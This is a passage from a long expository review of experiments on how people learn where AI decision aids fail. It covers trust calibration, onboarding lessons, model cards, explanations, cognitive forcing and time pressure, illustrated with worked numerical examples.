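The least and most skilled players agreed with the assistant about equally often, but the least skilled accepted 64% of its mistakes and the most skilled only 20%. The most skilled players' high *d*′ is mostly evidence that they knew about blood vessels, rather than that they had learned when the assistant failed. Working alone, they were right on 88% of videos. If they had ignored the assistant completely and been just as accurate, they would have agreed with about 88% of its right answers and 12% of its wrong ones, which is close to what they did.

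Guo and colleagues' method avoids this confusion by looking only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the system's. For this to work, the person has to answer before seeing the advice, which the Stall Catchers players did not do.

Players of middling skill gained most from the assistant that raised false alarms. The eight who had it went from 70% to 80%, while those with the other two assistants gained about four points, which could be chance. Inkpen and colleagues' explanation is that these players were already better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could reject many of the false alarms, and the assistant flagged stalls they would have missed. Yet only five of the 16 players who answered for that assistant knew that it erred more on flowing vessels. A person can use a system well where she can judge its output herself, but she needs to know its limits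 for the cases where she can't.

The players also rated the assistant's performance higher once the feedback stopped. Their average rating was 2.45 out of 5 after the 40 videos with feedback and 3.32 after the 40 without, although the assistant was right 75% of the time in both stages. Every player did the stages in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain part of the rise. Still, operators who seldom find out whether a system's recommendations were right should be wary if their opinion of it improves.

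### Which patterns people can learn

The Stall Catchers assistants made errors that were hard to summarise. Even the assistant prone to false alarms was right about 11 of 20 flowing vessels and missed one stalled vessel. Bansal and colleagues tested how much it matters whether errors are easy to summarise in their box-labelling game, where the true labels are random and knowledge of the subject doesn't help. They hired 25 online workers for each condition, gave them feedback after every round, and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying.

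One player's assistant failed on every small circle and on nothing else. After a costly mistake, she began to reject its advice on small red circles, but she kept accepting it on small blue ones and lost money several times. She eventually learned to reject those too, then made another mistake on a red one. Only after that did she treat all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came before round 45, so she needed dozens of rounds with immediate feedback to learn a rule that depended only on size and shape.

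Players did better when a single combination of features, such as "red square", covered all the errors than when they had to learn two combinations. They generally did worse when they could see more features of each object, probably because there were more patterns to consider. If every feature has two values, three features allow 12 two-feature combinations like "small circle", and ten allow 180.

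Players found it harder to improve when the assistant's errors were more random. They still improved in conditions where it was always right outside the pattern and wrong 70% or 85% of the time within it. The most discouraging result came when it was wrong 85% of the time within the pattern and 15% of the time outside it. Players barely improved, and the share who chose the better option stayed close to half.

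The payoffs may explain part of this. When the assistant never errs outside the pattern, accepting its advice there earns 4 cents a round. When it errs 15% of the time, accepting earns only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a player who gave up and rejected everything would lose very little. A real operator may have more to gain from persisting. But real systems tend to err both inside and outside any pattern an operator could identify. The recogniser is right on 58% of night pictures, so more than half of those an operator sees will seem to contradict the rule she needs to learn.

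### What an update does to this knowledge

An update can make what people have learned about a system obsolete, as players found in the earlier experiment when Bansal and colleagues raised the assistant's accuracy halfway through the game. They also defined which updates are safe. An update is *locally compatible* with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where that person correctly trusted the old one. It is *globally compatible* if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right, regardless of who uses it. A doctor who never trusted a system on elderly patients is unaffected if the new version starts to fail on them, but the same update will mislead a colleague who did trust it.

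Global compatibility is rarely achievable in full, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes with a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

An invented version of the game has eight equally common kinds of object: red or blue, square or circle, small or large. The old assistant fails on both small and large blue squares and is right on the other six kinds (75%). A player who has learned this accepts its advice only on those six kinds and earns 24 cents for every eight objects. If an update then fixes the failure on large blue squares but not on small ones, the assistant is right on seven kinds (87.5%) and *C* is 6/6. The player still earns 24 cents if she changes nothing, but she could earn 28 if she noticed that she can now accept the assistant's advice on large blue squares.

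Suppose instead that the updated assistant gets all blue squares right but fails on small red circles. Its accuracy is again 87.5%, but *C* is 5/6. If she keeps her old habits, she now earns 4 cents for every eight objects (5 × 4 − 16), a sixth of what she made with the less accurate assistant. A true announcement that accuracy had risen from 75% to 87.5% would give her no reason to look for the problem.

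Players in the experiment could learn the new pattern after an incompatible update because each loss appeared on the screen immediately. A doctor who relies on predictions of which patients will return to hospital would have to wait weeks to learn that a prediction was wrong.

### Expecting one general ability

People have opinions about AI in general before they use a system, though not about whether the box game's assistant can handle blue squares. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured how these general opinions affect what people learn. In the study, 203 US crowdworkers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds then saw the real scores. The researchers had matched the AI systems and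 the other people to be about equally accurate on each topic.

Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to answer 3.0 more questions per set than they had themselves, and another person to answer only 0.8 more. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for the other person but hardly lowered it for the AI, as if what was hard for them had little to do with what was hard for a machine.

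Feedback helped, mostly within the first four to six sets, but it did not remove the bias. After 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. The average participant rated the less accurate systems roughly level with herself, although they scored about three points lower than she did. Someone who believed this would misjudge the two terms of the acceptance rule relative to each other, and would think it made little difference whose answer she used even though her own was right far more often.

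Kelly and colleagues also tested whether participants thought of the AI as having one ability or several. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as depending on the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the test. They fitted one version to the participants' estimates with a single ability for the AI and another with a separate ability for each of the four topics, then checked both against estimates they had held back. The four-ability version gave a typical probability of 18% to the score a participant actually estimated, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a blind guess among the 13 possible scores. So participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others.

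Participants expected the AI's abilities across topics to rise and fall together much more than another person's, although the real scores of the AI systems and the people varied across topics in much the same way. After the first round with the less accurate AI systems, participants lowered their estimates by a similar amount on all four topics. Their first estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low, so lowering them made them less accurate. An operator who reasoned like this about the recogniser would trust it less by day after seeing it make errors at night.

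These AI systems were language models far weaker than those of 2026, so a person who expects a current model to beat her at trivia may be right. The belief that a system is about equally good at everything will probably cause trouble for longer, because a system can become much more accurate and still be better at some tasks than others.

People see how a model answers some questions, infer what else it can do, and then decide where to use it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the inference step the human generalisation function. The researchers collected data on these inferences and found them predictable. They also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to use them for.

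In an invented example, a weak model gets 98 of 100 easy questions right and 40 of 100 hard ones. Its users soon notice the failures on hard questions and use it only for easy ones, where it is right 98% of the time. A stronger model gets 92 of the easy questions right and 90 of the hard ones. Its users see it succeed on hard questions, assume it is reliable on easy ones too, and use it for everything, so it is right on 182 of 200 questions, or 91%. If one wrong answer does as much harm as 20 right ones do good, the weak model's users have a net gain worth 58 right answers (98 − 2 × 20), while the strong model's users have a net loss worth 178 (182 − 18 × 20).

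The researchers measured how people generalise as a group rather than individually, and they expect the pattern to change as people become more familiar with language models. Someone who has used a model every day for two years may no longer assume that it can do easy tasks because it can do hard ones.

### Newer studies of generative AI

Most of the systems above gave one short answer at a time, such as "stalled" or "defective". A generative system produces a whole text or picture, which can be partly right and may contain visible signs that something is wrong. Two studies from 2026 looked at what people learn from such output.

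*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption about easy and hard tasks directly. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed.

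They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The bid affects whether a person buys but not the price, so her best bid is what the chance is worth to her. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, that is 50 cents times the probability of success.

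People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Read as probabilities, these bids are 54%, 48% and 42%, although the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The size of each bid is hard to interpret because participants may have disliked risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt. The differences between groups are more informative because the researchers assigned people to them at random. A fall of 40 points in the tool's observed success lowered the bids by the equivalent of 12 points. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, but with only ten examples, a person with firm expectations would be right to shift by less than 40 points.

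Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance. A questionnaire did find a small difference in how useful participants thought AI would be to them, so what people said again didn't match what they did. The researchers suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of failures if they can see it clearly. Participants in this study could see it clearly because the examples ran in order of difficulty.

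This doesn't contradict Vafa and colleagues, because an average bid can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who bid 40 cents for complex diagrams and 6 for simple ones would have the same average as someone who bid 23 for everything, but only the first would have learned the pattern.

The other study, *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), did measure where people stepped in. It gave 45 crowdworkers 16 short passages of spoken French, each with a machine translation into English and a comprehension question. Participants could replace any sentence with a professional translation before a separate language model used the translation to answer the question. They earned up to 12 points when the model answered correctly, minus a share for each sentence they replaced, and lost six if they missed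 the error that made the answer wrong.

The researchers chose 11 passages with an error serious enough to spoil the answer and five without one. A participant who replaced nothing would have scored −6 in total (5 × 12 − 11 × 6), and one who replaced everything would have scored 0. Participants averaged 45, so they clearly had some idea of which sentences to distrust.

People who knew some French improved with practice, and those with intermediate French improved fastest, possibly because fluent speakers did well from the start. People with only basic French did not learn to find the errors and replaced more and more sentences to avoid the penalty. This would look like growing caution to anyone who counted only how often they accepted the machine's work.

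Participants quickly learned to distrust translations that sounded unnatural or incomplete, and translations of passages where the speech was noisy or a word sounded like another. They could see these cues in a single output. They had most trouble learning the effect of topic, which appeared only when they compared passages. The system did worse on sport than on science, but the passages weren't labelled by topic, and Han and colleagues think that people found it hard to recognise the topic while they worked.

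That is encouraging for systems whose errors look like errors, but less so for language models that write fluently whether they are right or wrong. The groups were also small, with 13 to 18 people at each level of French. Nearly 70% of the passages contained a serious error, so participants were right to expect one in most passages. An operator whose system fails once in 50 cases would have far fewer errors to learn from.

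### From crowdworkers to trained operators

All of these experiments except Stall Catchers relied on crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Such experiments are good for isolating causes because a researcher who controls the assistant can change the pattern of its errors and see the effect, which would be nearly impossible in a hospital or a command post. The finding that people learn simple patterns more easily than complicated ones is likely to hold outside the game, because it depends on how much anyone can remember and compare.

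These studies can't show how well a trained operator would do. A trained operator knows what a sensible answer looks like in her field, and the French speakers' results suggest that this helps. But the Stall Catchers players also knew their task, and most of them still could not describe the assistant's errors, although they had used it for only 80 videos. Kelly and colleagues call for researchers to ask the same questions of experts who work with an AI system regularly. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that researchers have typically treated decision-makers as static recipients of AI recommendations, even though working with AI can change how they think.

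A bigger difference is how much feedback people get. A player in the box game loses 16 cents the moment she accepts a wrong label, but an officer who rejects a proposed target may never find out whether the software was right. An operator's own decisions can also keep her from getting the evidence she needs. If she overrides every night label without checking any, and an update then makes the recogniser reliable at night, she won't learn of the improvement from her work.

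Short experiments also leave out rare failures, which may be the most dangerous. Suppose fog affects 1% of pictures and the recogniser gets half of those wrong. Over 150 pictures, about as many rounds as Bansal and colleagues' players had, an operator has a 47% chance of seeing no errors in fog (0.995¹⁵⁰), even if she finds out the right answer every time. If she does see one, she has to spot the pattern from one or two examples. A supervisor who pooled the records of 20 such operators would have about 15 examples.

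## Experiments on teaching people where a system fails

A supervisor who finds a pattern of errors in her operators' pooled records has to explain it to them in a way that changes what they do. Researchers have tried several methods, from a one-line warning on the screen to lessons written by an algorithm. The outputs people accept are better evidence of whether a method works than the trust they report in the system.

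### A warning on each doubtful case

The simplest method is to tell people the system's error rate whenever a case belongs to a group the system handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings on 225 crowdworkers, who separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, labelled satellite images or named birds. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus warnings, such as a note that the AI is 20% accurate on this type of case.

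The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak group (for example, reviews under 50 words) and one of five in another (reviews with more than three exclamation marks). The warnings appeared only on the ten cases in the weak groups. All participants who had the AI were told it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases, or 73%.

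People with the AI and the warnings beat people working alone by about 14 points on the review task and 8 on the bird task. People with the AI but no warnings did not do significantly better than people working alone. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task between the two groups that had the AI, and this is the comparison that isolates the effect of the warnings. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

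The warnings most clearly helped with two species of woodpecker that the AI confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, but people who also got the warning did not. People could tell the woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look closely. On satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help, so neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference.

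The warnings did not improve accuracy on the doubtful reviews, probably because participants could not spot a fake themselves. But a review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is usually right. Anyone who reversed its answer on all ten marked reviews and accepted the rest would have got 26 of 30 right (87%). The participants averaged less than the 73% they would have got by accepting every answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the warnings left people unsure what to do, and an instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better.

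The warnings may also have affected cases without a warning. On ordinary reviews, people with the AI alone scored roughly 14 points higher than people without it, and people who also had warnings scored roughly 21 points higher. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people see an AI as more dependable elsewhere once its weak spots are marked. This is plausible, but the difference between the two groups with the AI was not significant. Their ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ either.

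### Lessons written by an algorithm

Participants in that experiment saw the warning when they needed it, so they did not have to remember anything. Onboarding is more demanding because people have to recognise a doubtful case on their own. In an earlier study by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, participants looked at examples and described for themselves where a simulated AI was strong or weak. Only half described these strengths and weaknesses accurately, and those who did performed better.

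In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore built an algorithm that finds the patterns and puts them into words.

1. The researchers collect examples with the correct answer, the AI's answer and the answer of a person working alone. They also record whether a person who could see the AI's answer chose to use it, which captures people's existing habits. The AI must not have trained on these examples, or it would look too accurate.

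2. For each example, the algorithm compares the loss from the person's answer with the loss from the AI's. If the person's is greater, the better choice is to use the AI. Otherwise it is to ignore the AI.

3. Software converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Similar examples lie close together, and so do images and the phrases that describe them.

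4. The algorithm searches this map for a region that deserves a lesson. An example with embedding *e* and AI answer *a* belongs to the region if ‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*, where *c* is the region's centre, *γ* its radius and *w* a set of weights that stretch it in some directions. The algorithm adjusts all three to maximise the gain:

   *G* = sum over the region of (loss from people's present habit − loss from following the rule)

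   The region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same choice should be better for most of its examples.

5. It then looks for another region, calculating the gain as if people already followed the earlier rules.

6. A language model writes a description of each region from 15 examples inside it and five outside. The algorithm finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to take account of both. In the researchers' example, a first draft described highways at night. After a comparison with a busy city street, the description also mentioned that the highways were uncongested.

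The gain distinguishes this method from a list of errors. Suppose operators of the image recogniser accept every label. In a region of 50 night pictures, they get 29 right but would get 40 right using their own judgement, so a lesson about that region has a gain of 11. If they already ignored the recogniser at night, the gain would be zero and the algorithm would leave the lesson out, however badly the recogniser did.

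In each lesson, the learner answers one example while looking at the AI's output, then finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description of the region, the advice to use or ignore the AI there, how well people and the AI each do, and a gallery of similar examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, 50 people per condition decided whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. In the second, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. In some conditions, the screen also showed the matching rule as a recommendation during the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

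| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With AI and lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| With AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct answer per 20 photographs. This was the only statistically significant improvement over people who had the AI without lessons. People who had taken the lessons were also quicker, at 5.9 seconds per photograph compared with 7.8.

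It is less certain that the rules themselves made the difference. Another group practised on examples from a rival method and got feedback but no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, not significantly better than with no lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues infer that familiarity with the task does not explain their own result. But scores from the two kinds of lesson differ by only 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4, so practice with feedback may account for much of the gain. The algorithm also did poorly when the researchers simulated an AI with known weak regions in the road photographs. The regions the algorithm found scored 0.02 for overlap with the true ones, on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1.

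The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 scored 20 points higher than the participants, so there were few questions where they could do better by ignoring it. Its explanations also sometimes included a statement that it could not determine which answer was right, and the researchers think this already warned people when to be careful. Recommendations without lessons may have done harm. Accuracy was five points lower with these recommendations, although the drop was not significant after a correction for multiple tests, and participants took six seconds longer per question.

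### Model cards and system cards

Everyone in these experiments, with or without lessons, first read a one-page "human-AI card". It resembles a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is weak. It draws on a 2019 study by Carrie Cai and colleagues on what medical practitioners need to know when they start working with an AI system. The card states the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data, what its developers trained it to do, and its accuracy overall and for several subgroups. It also gives the average accuracy of people working alone. System makers seldom provide this figure, which a new operator can use as a first estimate of *q*, her own chance of being right.

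A subgroup figure can be correct but hard to use. The card for the traffic-light task, for example, gave the AI's accuracy as 86% for photographs without traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. A person who knew which kind she was looking at would already have the answer. She could use the figures only as a hint that the AI misses lights more often than it reports lights that aren't there. The card's figure for roads without cars (83%) is easier to apply, because she can usually see whether there are cars.

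The experiments cannot show what the card contributed, because every group had it. People who read the card but had no lessons scored about the same with the AI (77.2%) as without it (78.5%), so the card alone did not make the AI useful to them. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that the card may still have kept these people from doing worse.

AI companies publish longer documents, usually called system cards, with many new models. An operator can learn from them only if she reads them. The studies in this section don't show whether she would, because their participants had to go through the material before they could start, and sometimes had to pass a test on it. Some products may also come with little to read. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 review of dermatology apps found inconsistent transparency about the evidence behind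 them.

### The dispute over explanations

Unlike a card, which describes a system in general, an explanation gives reasons for a single output. For instance, a program may highlight the part of a scan that most influenced its diagnosis. Supporters of explainable AI expect users to notice bad reasons and reject the output.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people work with an AI, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

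This may explain why earlier studies had found a benefit. Bansal and colleagues point out that those improvements appeared only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the two together. In such a task, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will help. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and explanations raise the number of answers people accept from 80 to 90 without helping them choose which. Someone who gets 60% right on her own goes from 76 correct answers to 78, while someone who gets 90% right on her own goes from 82 to 81. Telling the first person to accept more answers would have produced the same gain, so the gain doesn't show that she understood the AI better.

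Other researchers have found benefits that are harder to dismiss in this way. As part of a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, researchers studied players of the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could hand some of the work to an AI helper, which was useful in some situations and harmful in others, so they benefited from learning when to use it. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that explanations improved both the players' mental models and their results. Players became better at judging when the helper would do well, and they acted on those judgements. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

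Players saw these explanations while studying replays of the helper's games. For each action, the screen showed the helper's prediction of how well the action would turn out and the circumstances that had led to it, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of the player's own marines. Players could compare many actions and learn what the helper's successes had in common. This is closer to Mozannar and colleagues' lessons than to a justification that people read while deciding.

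An earlier version of the game had limited success because the helper's behaviour was too complicated to explain to non-experts in about an hour. Druce and colleagues also tried to explain an AI that played the arcade game Amidar well, but could not get sensible explanations. The AI's score collapsed when they removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, though neither change should have made the game harder. They concluded that the AI had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general rule that anyone could explain.

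A 2025 study by Moritz von Zahn and colleagues also had a positive result. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, explanations that showed how a person's reasoning differed from the model's helped people judge their own knowledge and decide what to delegate.

The findings are compatible if an explanation's value depends on whether it helps a person tell right outputs from wrong ones. A box drawn around a supposed traffic light helps because the person can look inside it, but a fluent sentence supporting an exam answer may not, because she would need to know the subject to spot the error. Mozannar and colleagues likewise suggest that explanations often fail because they do not let people verify the answer.

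### Confidence scores and worded uncertainty

An operator with a good confidence score might not need to learn the error boundary. If the recogniser's score matched its accuracy both by day and by night, its operator would know which labels to override without noticing that the low-scoring ones were made at night. This works only if the score is calibrated for the conditions in which the operator uses it.

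Ventura and colleagues' skin-cancer system shows a reliability score beside its score for how likely a mole is to be malignant. The reliability score measures how closely the image resembles those the model trained on. In one example, the malignancy score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11. The low reliability score was meant to warn the user to treat the 98 with caution, because the image did not closely resemble the training images.

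Language models usually express confidence in prose, and readers can mistake length for competence. Koch describes a 2025 experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants judged whether a language model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch also cites the study as evidence that calibrated statements of uncertainty can partly reduce overreliance.

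In an experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, summarised by Koch, participants' confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect persisted after the AI was gone. This effect would distort an operator's *q* as well as *p*, the chance that the system is right, even if the AI's score were perfectly calibrated.

### Answering before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing" designs require people to think before they can defer to an AI, for example by making them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Ventura and colleagues, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance even where explanations were available.

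Suppose the operator labels all 1,000 pictures first, and her errors are again unrelated to the recogniser's. She will find the roughly 260 disagreements counted earlier. The recogniser is right on 180 of those, or 69%, so if she doesn't know that its accuracy differs between day and night, her best choice is still to accept its label every time. Her accuracy stays at 90%, the same as if she had accepted every label without looking.

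If the operator can check the 260 pictures on which she and the recogniser disagree, she will catch about 80 of its 100 errors. An operator who knows that the recogniser fails at night could check the 200 night pictures and catch 84. One who knows this and also answers first could check only the 90 or so night pictures on which they disagree and catch about 67. Answering before seeing the recogniser's answer is therefore a partial substitute for knowing where it fails, but she has to answer every case herself.

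### Knowing the limits and general distrust

An operator who hears about a system's failures may come to trust all of its outputs less. Experimenters cannot tell this from her acceptance rate alone, so they must check whether she rejects the outputs that are likely to be wrong or just rejects more of them. If she overrode 200 of the recogniser's labels at random, for example, her accuracy would fall from 90% to 88%.

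Judging by how often participants used the AI's answers, the specific warnings and lessons did more than make people distrust the AI. General distrust would have reduced use, but participants who took Mozannar and colleagues' lessons used the AI's answer on 25.5% of the traffic-light photographs, compared with 16.5% for those who had no lessons, and they were right more often. However, neither Mozannar and colleagues nor Cabrera and colleagues included a group that received only a general warning that the AI makes mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the specific content and how much from closer attention.

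Ventura and colleagues tested how learning of a weakness affects users' trust. They divided 418 UK adults into five groups, and each participant rated 15 of the skin-cancer system's predictions. One group saw no examples beforehand. Three groups saw two example predictions, either both confident, both unconfident or one of each. The last group saw one of each, and also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same mole could change the prediction a lot.

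The group that saw this weakness trusted the predictions about 6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the group that saw no examples. But they did not trust the predictions significantly more than people who saw the same kind of examples without the weakness, so the extra trust may have come from having more information. The averages don't show whether people became more wary of the less reliable predictions. Participants gave ratings but made no diagnoses, so the study did not test whether seeing the weakness affects decisions.

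Ventura and colleagues concluded that the predictions people happened to see mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between case-by-case trust and the system's actual performance, and the introduction accounted for about 3%. Some of the difference between these two figures comes from how the gap is measured. If two people both rate their trust at 70, but one sees a system that is right 70% of the time and the other sees one that is right 50% of the time, their gaps are 0 and 20 points even though they reacted identically. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases explained 6% of the variation and the introduction added 5%.

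Participants' trust also did not match performance any more closely over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

### When better understanding makes no difference or does harm

Some instruction improves people's knowledge of a system without helping them catch its errors. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates and filters the tool's suggestions. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

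The second group knew more about how the tool worked, as intended. But their letters needed about two-thirds of a standard deviation more corrections per word, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Independent ratings of relevance, flow and tone did not differ between the groups. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the tool may have trusted it too much, or paid more attention to content than to spelling.

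The result is tentative. Native English speakers made up 67% of the first group and 42% of the second, which could have affected how many mistakes each group noticed. The researchers found no sign that language background explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but with 24 people in each group they could have missed an effect. The difference was reversed in their eight-person pilot, where 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the tool worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the others.

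Neither video taught people where the system fails, so the effect, even if real, is not an argument against teaching that. The longer video explained the mechanism, but knowing that a language model predicts likely continuations does not help anyone spot a misspelt word. Most participants in both groups noticed mistakes anyway, but had difficulty acting on what they noticed while writing under time pressure.

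An operator who knows a system's limits can also misjudge her own. Koch cites an experiment by Gaole He and colleagues with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. AI help does not necessarily correct misjudgements of this kind. In a study by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, which Koch also reviews, a language model raised people's scores on reasoning problems by about 3 points, but they still overestimated their scores by about 4.

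Mozannar and colleagues' lessons teach people about their own limits as well as the AI's. Each learner finds out whether her answer was right and sees how well people generally do on that kind of case.

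## Experiments under time pressure and on military tasks

An operator who has learned where a system fails still needs time to use that knowledge. She has to notice that a case is doubtful, decide whether to trust the output and, if she rejects it, find a better answer. In a hurry, she may check less, fall back on her first impression of the system, or miss signs that a case is doubtful.

The effect can be large, as in the image recogniser example. An operator who has time to look and replaces the recogniser's labels on night pictures with her own gets 944 of 1,000 right, compared with 900 if she accepts every label. If she only glimpses each picture, and mistakes 30 of the 200 night pictures for daylight ones and 80 of the 800 daylight pictures for night ones, she gets about 923 right and loses roughly half the benefit of knowing that the recogniser fails at night. If haste also lowers her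 own accuracy from 80% to 70%, she gets 898 right, slightly fewer than if she didn't know about the problem.

So an operator who relies on a system more when she is in a hurry isn't necessarily making a mistake. Haste lowers *q*, her own chance of being right, but usually leaves *p*, the system's chance, unchanged. Once her accuracy on night pictures falls below 58%, she should accept the recogniser's labels even at night. Evidence that people accept more advice under time pressure therefore doesn't show overreliance without evidence of how well they would have done alone in the same time.

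### Puzzles with a 30-second limit

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants answered seven puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

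For each puzzle, participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer about half the time and the intuitive wrong answer otherwise, with a short justification in both cases.

One of the three experiments varied the time available. Of its 485 participants (138 from a university laboratory's pool and 347 online), 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no limit. Late answers counted as wrong. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot. The last two rows of the table cover only the puzzles on which participants opened the chatbot, about half of them.

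| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Right with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Participants followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit as without it. In both cases, they followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, or slightly more often, so they were poor at telling the two apart. The chatbot's errors were hard to spot because they matched what many people would have thought of first. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of AI in pathology, calls it "false confirmation" when an AI's error reinforces a mistake the person has already made.

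The time limit lowered accuracy by 13 or 14 points, whether or not the chatbot was available. The chatbot was right only about half the time, but anyone who copied all its answers within the limit would still have scored well above the 38.9% that hurried participants achieved. By that standard, participants relied on it too little, though they could not have known this because nobody told them how accurate it was.

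Gupta (2026) cited a more alarming figure from the same paper in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in the *Stanford Daily*. Gupta wrote that the 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" of people giving in to the chatbot when it was wrong instead of overruling it. The figure comes from Shaw and Nave's analysis of the puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, sorted by what the participant did next. In this table, the percentages without a time limit are calculated from the changes they report.

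| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | about 6% | 14% |

The odds compare only the first two rows. They roughly tripled, from about 4 to 1 (76 / 18) to about 13 to 1 (80 / 6), but the share of participants who followed the wrong advice rose by only about four points. Most of the change in the odds came from the fall in correct answers among those who rejected the advice. Shaw and Nave's estimate of the ratio, 3.2, is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.9. The 80% is higher than the 72.3% in the earlier table, perhaps because the two analyses treated late answers differently.

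The time limit therefore reduced accuracy mainly by leaving people too little time to work out the right answer after they had rejected the chatbot's advice. They doubted the chatbot about as often as before. An operator choosing between two answers is better placed, because if she is right to reject "military", the answer must be "civilian". For other questions, she needs to know in advance what to do if she doubts the system and has no time to investigate, such as withholding fire or passing the case to a colleague.

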